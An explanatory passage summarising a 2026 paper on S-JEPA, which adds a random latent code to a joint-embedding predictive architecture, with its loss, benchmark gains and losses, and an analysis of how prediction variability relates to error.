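A standard JEPA predicts one vector even when several outcomes are plausible. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, instead give the predictor a random code $z$ of 128 numbers. If $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the vectors of the visible and hidden parts, their S-JEPA minimizes

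$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big\|\mathrm{sg}(h_y)-g(h_x,z)\big\|^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h_x,h_y)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_x)\big)$$

During training, the distribution $q$ can use the hidden part to choose a suitable code. The second term penalizes codes that are unlikely under $p$, which depends only on the visible part. Without this penalty, the code could contain the answer. After training, the model draws codes from $p$, and each one gives a different prediction.

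The method needs no labels and increases the number of parameters by about 1 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5 to 78.3 percent for the larger of two models, but on iNaturalist it fell from 48.4 to 44.3 percent. Each result comes from a single run. Among other variational JEPAs, VJEPA predicts sequences of future vectors, while Var-JEPA also reconstructs the data, according to Giakoumoglou and colleagues.

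We can see what the predictor leaves undetermined by varying the random code. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the predictions into images and kept the decoder's own random input fixed, so any difference between the images came from the code. The images differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in obvious ones such as sky or grass. We can't tell from this what any of the code's 128 numbers means, or whether the encoder's coordinates are disentangled.

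The same team drew 50 codes per image and mapped how much the predictions varied at each patch. Across all images, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the prediction error. Within single images, the correlation averaged only 0.16, and it was zero or negative in about a quarter of them. The map is therefore a weak guide to where the model is wrong within an image.
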